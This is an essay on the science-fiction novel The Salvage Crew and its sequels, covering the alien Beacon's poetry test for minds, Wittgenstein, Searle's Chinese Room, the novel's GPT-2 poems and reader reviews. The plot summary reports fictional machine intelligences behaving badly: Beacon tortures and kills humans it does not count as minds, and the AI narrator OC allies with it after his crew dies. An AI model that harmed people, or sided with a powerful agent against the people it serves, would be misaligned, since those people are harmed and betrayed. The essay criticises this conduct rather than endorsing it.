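| **Flesh** | An animal, or a worker who makes no art | A human poet such as Li Bai |
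| **Machine** | A service android such as Shen | OC and other digitised humans |

Beacon itself classes OC and the other digitised humans as literary machines. The other entries are examples that fit Beacon's definitions. Beacon thinks only literary machines are advanced enough to be worth contacting. Li Bai, whose poems helped train the program that wrote OC's poems, would not qualify.

A poem might show that its author is literary, but it can't show why being biological should count against anyone. On the novel's Goodreads page, the reviewer donna backshall offers a practical reason. Humans live for 80 to 100 years, and crossing the galaxy takes far longer, so perhaps only minds in machine bodies can make the trip. That would give Beacon a sensible reason to prefer long-lived correspondents, but not to torment short-lived ones.

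### The lion turned round

Wijeratne told Runalong the Shelves that the idea goes back to a 2018 conference in Mozambique, where he was presenting a paper on political bot networks. During a smoking break he heard someone say, "The Internet is real, but not actual." He stole a bottle of wine to keep the conversation going, and they argued about the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for a use of words together with the activity it belongs to. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. The assistant understands "slab" if he knows what to do when the builder shouts it. Joking, praying and telling stories are other language games, and the same word can be used differently in each. Wittgenstein also wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. On the usual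 reading, a lion's life is so unlike ours that we wouldn't know what he was doing with his words, even if we recognised every one.

Over the next year Wijeratne reversed the remark, imagining an alien to whom humans were the lions, producing satellite signals, binary code and mathematics that it neither understood nor cared about. The alien would accept only somebody playing a language game as a sign of intelligence. Wijeratne, who already had a program that wrote poems, found an example of such a game when he quoted T. S. Eliot in another research paper and reread *The Waste Land*. He had no idea what Eliot was talking about in any particular line, but felt that he somehow understood the poem.

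The example is less convincing than the question. Wijeratne could respond to Eliot's "fear in a handful of dust" because he shares Eliot's language, much of his reading and the prospect of dying, but Beacon shares none of these. If Wittgenstein was right that we couldn't understand a lion that could talk, Beacon should find a poem about exile as baffling as the satellites.

The plot partly answers this, because Beacon studies humans before it talks to OC. It searches Shen's mind and complains that the android's memory "BLEEDS, WEAVES METAPHORS", in a passage that Hendel quotes. When Beacon asks Shen what its purpose is, Shen gives a default answer. Beacon calls this boring four times, objects to "YET ANOTHER CANNED RESPONSE" and then asks about the United Nations. By the time OC recites his poem, Beacon has had some practice at this kind of test.

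### From the periodic table to a poem

OC and Beacon don't begin with poetry. Wijeratne's foreword says that he based the opening of their conversation on work by the mathematician Carl DeVito and the linguist R. T. Oehrle, who had designed a language for communication between alien societies. He left out the language itself and kept its four assumptions about the two societies:

1. Both can count and do arithmetic.
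2. Both recognise the chemical elements and the periodic table.
3. Both have measured how matter behaves as a solid, liquid or gas.
4. Both know enough chemistry to carry out chemical calculations.

With these, two strangers can build a vocabulary without an object to point at. For example, hydrogen has one proton and oxygen has eight, so the numbers 1 and 8 can stand for them. Water, which has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, can then be written as two 1s and an 8. Ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together only at one temperature and pressure, so both sides can use that point to define units.

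An exchange like this can establish that somebody is listening and knows some chemistry. But a functional machine could know the same facts, so Beacon needs something else to decide whether OC is worth its time. The reasoning behind its test runs roughly as follows:

1. A poem makes sense only within a language game.
2. Anyone who can write a poem that makes sense must therefore grasp meanings that other players share.
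3. OC writes one.
4. OC therefore has a mind, and because he is also a machine, Beacon should contact him.

The poem that persuades Beacon, which Hendel prints in full, is a plea for safe passage. The speaker complains of exile in a region of thieves, says his people came "To pick flowers, harmless" and that nobody told them about "a Celestial Majesty", and vows to leave for good. The grammar is shaky, but the poem is quite good diplomacy because OC admits the trespass, gives an excuse and flatters the owner.

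### What the poem proves

In the story, OC writes the poem, but Hendel says that it came from GPT-2. Wijeratne's foreword says only that "much of" the book's poetry is AI-generated, without saying which poems he edited. This poem fits the plot so neatly that he probably selected or adjusted it with care.

Either way, the poem undermines the claim that only someone who grasps shared meanings can write a poem that makes sense. If Wijeratne had sent Beacon the same lines and credited them to his program, Beacon would have had to class GPT-2 as a literary machine. A mind was certainly involved, since Wijeratne picked the poems, but he is flesh, so by its own rule Beacon should have ended contact with him.

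Readers contribute some of the meaning too. The line "Four conquerors breaking rock" will remind a reader who knows the plot of OC and his three salvagers. Wijeratne may have chosen the line for that reason, or changed the number, or it may be a coincidence that readers mistake for a reference through apophenia. Beacon is at least as likely to make this kind of mistake, because its builders made it to look for minds.

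The test also misses some real minds. Simon, Anna and Milo quarrel, grieve and meet the challenges they face, but Beacon doesn't recognize them as minds. Plenty of people have never written a poem, and some intelligent people can't follow poetry. MarilynW, on Goodreads, took a star off the novel partly because she was "lost with poetry", but restored it after sleeping on it. Beacon would also ignore Vijayalakshmi, another Goodreads reader, who reviewed the book in verse, because she is human.

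Beacon is right about OC, who was a man who left home and never went back. He knows what exile is, and he uses the poem to apologise and to ask for his crew's safety. In Wittgenstein's terms he is playing the language game, while GPT-2 had only predicted which words would come next. Beacon can't tell the difference from a single poem, and would get better evidence from a long conversation, by asking OC what he meant and watching whether he kept his promise. The test was also more plausible in 2020, when a machine that wrote passable verse was a novelty, than it is now that chatbots do it in seconds.

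### Searle's Chinese Room

Unudurti writes in The Hindu that between the novel's "bloodbaths" he found several ideas to ponder, including John Searle's Chinese Room. In 1980 Searle, an American philosopher, imagined a man alone in a room, using a rule book to answer messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. People outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand the messages. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand language merely by running a program because, like the man, it only follows rules for handling symbols.

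GPT-2 is a good real-life example, since it produced imitation Chinese poetry without ever having seen a river or the moon. OC, a digitised human, is a harder case for Searle. OC also runs as software, so on Searle's view the program alone wouldn't guarantee that he understands anything, however well he writes. Searle was sure about understanding only in brains, or in machines that could reproduce what brains physically do. That nearly reverses Beacon's ranking, because Searle could be sure that the human poet understands but not that OC does.

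Searle's critics reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Readers who have followed OC's worries through the whole novel will probably side with the critics. But the book is not evidence that software could have an inner life, because Wijeratne invented OC's.

Wijeratne knew this argument from Watts's *Blindsight*, which he lists among his inspirations on his page for the novel, especially the conversations between the human ship *Theseus* and the alien *Rorschach*. The crew in *Blindsight* come to suspect that *Rorschach* is a Chinese Room, fluent in English without understanding any of it. *The Salvage Crew* reverses the roles, with the alien trying to find out whether the human machine has a mind.

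### Hendel's objection to the ending

Hendel thinks the last chapters betray the rest of the novel. He argues that OC's defining trait is his refusal to treat less intelligent beings as resources to exploit, and that his sympathy for the crew and anger at Black Orchid make the story work. Beacon spends much of the plot torturing people because it doesn't recognise them as intelligent, and it taunts Shen while taking Shen's mind apart. Hendel sees the same cruelty in Beacon as in Black Orchid, so he says it seems to be the story's ultimate villain. OC could flee into space or sacrifice himself to save his crew, but he joins forces with Beacon and prepares to lead humanity out to meet others like Beacon.

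Hendel considers whether the ending could work as a tragedy in which OC betrays the qualities that had defined him and leaves readers wondering whether he ever had them. Hendel rejects this reading because of how the final chapter handles the alliance. OC mourns the people Beacon's actions have killed but accepts the historic role Beacon offers him, and Beacon shows no remorse. Hendel concludes that Wijeratne wanted to comment on the validity of computer-generated art and changed the subject too late, leaving a dissonance "that cannot be reconciled".

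Some of OC's behaviour has a decent excuse. Beacon may be able to wipe out humanity, Anna is still alive, and refusing such a creature could be fatal for everyone. Beacon is also less blameworthy than PCS, because it harmed people without realising that they had minds, while PCS knows exactly who its workers are. But Beacon's principles don't improve when it learns the truth about OC. It decides that digitised humans count, but its rule would still exclude Simon and Milo. Hendel is right to object that OC goes home and exposes PCS for letting workers die, then goes into partnership with the being that caused many of their troubles.

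His case against the tragic reading is weaker. A person can grieve sincerely and still take the promotion, and a narrator who had betrayed his crew would be unlikely to say so. Mike Finn and Runalong the Shelves both noticed that OC is less human than he thinks he is. Readers can therefore find a tragedy in the book, even if Wijeratne gives little sign that he intended one.

Part of the trouble with the ending may come from how Wijeratne wrote the novel. The foreword describes Tennyson's "Ulysses" recurring in his dreams "as a starship casting off into the depths of space", so he had long had a voyage outward in mind. In Tennyson's poem an ageing king leaves his home and his duties to sail away with his old crew, which some readers find heroic and others irresponsible. Programs that generated random events then supplied much of the suffering in the middle of the novel. Making Beacon responsible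 for many of those events turned bad luck into cruelty, and it meant that the sponsor of the grand departure at the end was a torturer.

Other readers also disagreed about the turn. On Goodreads, Allison Hurd compared the book to three novellas mashed together and complained that a new plot begins about 85 per cent of the way through. Kaa felt that Wijeratne hadn't prepared readers for the revelation. Trish loved it, and Bee said the ending "blew me away". Mike Finn thought Wijeratne had been playing a language game with him since the first page, teaching him the concepts he would need when Beacon appeared. Poddar, in the Mithila Review, recommended a second reading because pieces of the final idea are scattered through the book. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that the narrator and his crew may escape their dilemmas through "some kind of Transcendence", although two of the three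 crew members die.

### Beacon in the sequels

The sequel, *Pilgrim Machines*, came out on 17 September 2024. Its narrator is Blue Cherry Blossom, a huge PCS cargo ship who, like OC, was once a person. Andrew Liptak's review, *Sailing off the edge of the map*, describes Beacon as a superintelligence that has "thrown us a lifeline". Beacon gave OC an interstellar map and directions for building advanced technology, which Blue Cherry Blossom and her crew use to travel towards the centre of the galaxy. The gift is also a test and an invitation. Runalong the Shelves' *Pilgrim Machines by Yudhanjaya Wijeratne* notes that Beacon is still more interested in human poetry than in technical specifications.

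Neither reviewer mentions anyone holding Beacon accountable for Simon and Milo, or says what happens to OC after he hands over the map. Both describe a story about wonder. Blue Cherry Blossom comes to see human commerce and politics as small, and Runalong the Shelves writes that humans are "now the ants to these ancient giants". Beacon had used the same comparison to insult Shen. The change of tone supports Hendel's view that Wijeratne didn't mean the alliance as a tragedy. PCS seems to have survived OC's revelations, since Michael Burnam-Fink, a Goodreads reader, says Beacon gives the company the new drive.

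Wijeratne remained interested in how Beacon communicates. In his afterword to the sequel, he says he took the idea of a "topography of conversation" from *Outer Wilds*, a space exploration game in which players translate alien writing laid out in branching spirals.

The third book, *Choir of Hatred*, came out on 15 April 2025 (Aethon Books, 2025). It follows the Rubber Ducks, mercenaries who pose as a catering company and are led by an AI with suspect memories. Wijeratne (2025) says the book explains how a ship body called the Hestia Alpha got to where it was in *The Salvage Crew*, and that the rest "stands largely apart". He doesn't mention Beacon or OC's fate.

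The book does contain another intelligence test. In *Afterword to Choir of Hatred*, Wijeratne traces it to the *Mahavamsa*, a chronicle written by Sri Lankan monks. In 248 BC the monk Mahinda met King Devanampiya Tissa out hunting and questioned him before teaching him Buddhism. In the traditional version, Mahinda points to a mango tree and gets the king to agree that there are other mango trees, and also trees that aren't mangoes. He then asks whether there is any tree besides all of those, and the king answers that there is the one Mahinda pointed to.

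Wijeratne realised some years after *The Salvage Crew* that Mahinda's test was a problem in set theory, the mathematics of collections. If you take away the other mango trees and everything that isn't a mango tree, one tree remains. Unlike Beacon's test, it has a correct answer, though a simple program could find it. Mahinda's purpose was also more modest than Beacon's, since he only wanted to know whether the king could follow his teaching.

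### Reviews, lists and ratings

The Indian writer and editor Gautam Bhatia made the most ambitious comparison in *Sri Lankan speculative fiction lifts off*, a July 2023 essay for the magazine Himal Southasian. He reads the book as a direct response to *Blindsight*, but names Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961) as its closest predecessor. In Lem's novel, three people try to communicate with an intelligent ocean that covers a planet and reflects their own fear and guilt back to them. Wijeratne confirms the influence on his page, though he cites Andrei Tarkovsky's film version. Beacon also covers a planet and appears in the shape of someone the crew know. The main difference is that Lem's scientists never learn what the ocean wants, while OC manages to communicate with Beacon through a single poem.

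Oleksandr Zholud, on Goodreads, thought of another Lem novel, *The Invincible* (1964), in which a spaceship's crew face swarms of tiny machines. Those swarms are closer to the infection that ruins Simon.

Bhatia also enjoyed the allusions and called the book "riotously intertextual". He found references to Joe Haldeman, Ridley Scott and Philip K. Dick, and quotations from Shakespeare, Nietzsche and Tennyson. He connected this mixture to growing up in a former colony, where children learn both local legends and the English classics. A Goodreads reader named sashi screamed after spotting a line from the rock band My Chemical Romance.

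Poddar praised the treatment of capitalism, language games and AI but wanted more from the secondary characters, whose personalities seemed "conveniently shaped to fit into the plot". Several Goodreads readers agreed. The criticism is plausible, since the crew began as generated statistics. Hendel, however, still cared about them.

Liptak put the novel on Polygon's list of the best science fiction and fantasy of 2020. He later praised the sequel just as warmly, so some of the series' critical praise comes from one person. Wijeratne's page calls the first book an Audible and Washington Post bestseller. Religion News Service's report that the book was popular on Audible supports the first claim, but Wijeratne is the only source for the second. The Morning attributes the book's wide audience to its mixture of spirituality and science fiction, and to Fillion.

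Ratings on Goodreads in spring 2026 were more moderate.

| | Five stars | Four | Three | Two | One | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Salvage Crew* | 531 | 925 | 844 | 277 | 69 | 2,646 | 3.59 |
| *Pilgrim Machines* | 88 | 43 | 28 | 5 | 6 | 170 | 4.19 |

About 55 per cent of the first book's ratings were four or five stars, and only 13 per cent were one or two. Many people bought it to hear Fillion, including some who rarely read science fiction of this kind. Peter Berkrot reads the sequel, which Wijeratne admits drew less attention at launch. The sequel's higher average rating doesn't prove it is a better book, because people who disliked *The Salvage Crew* had little reason to try it.
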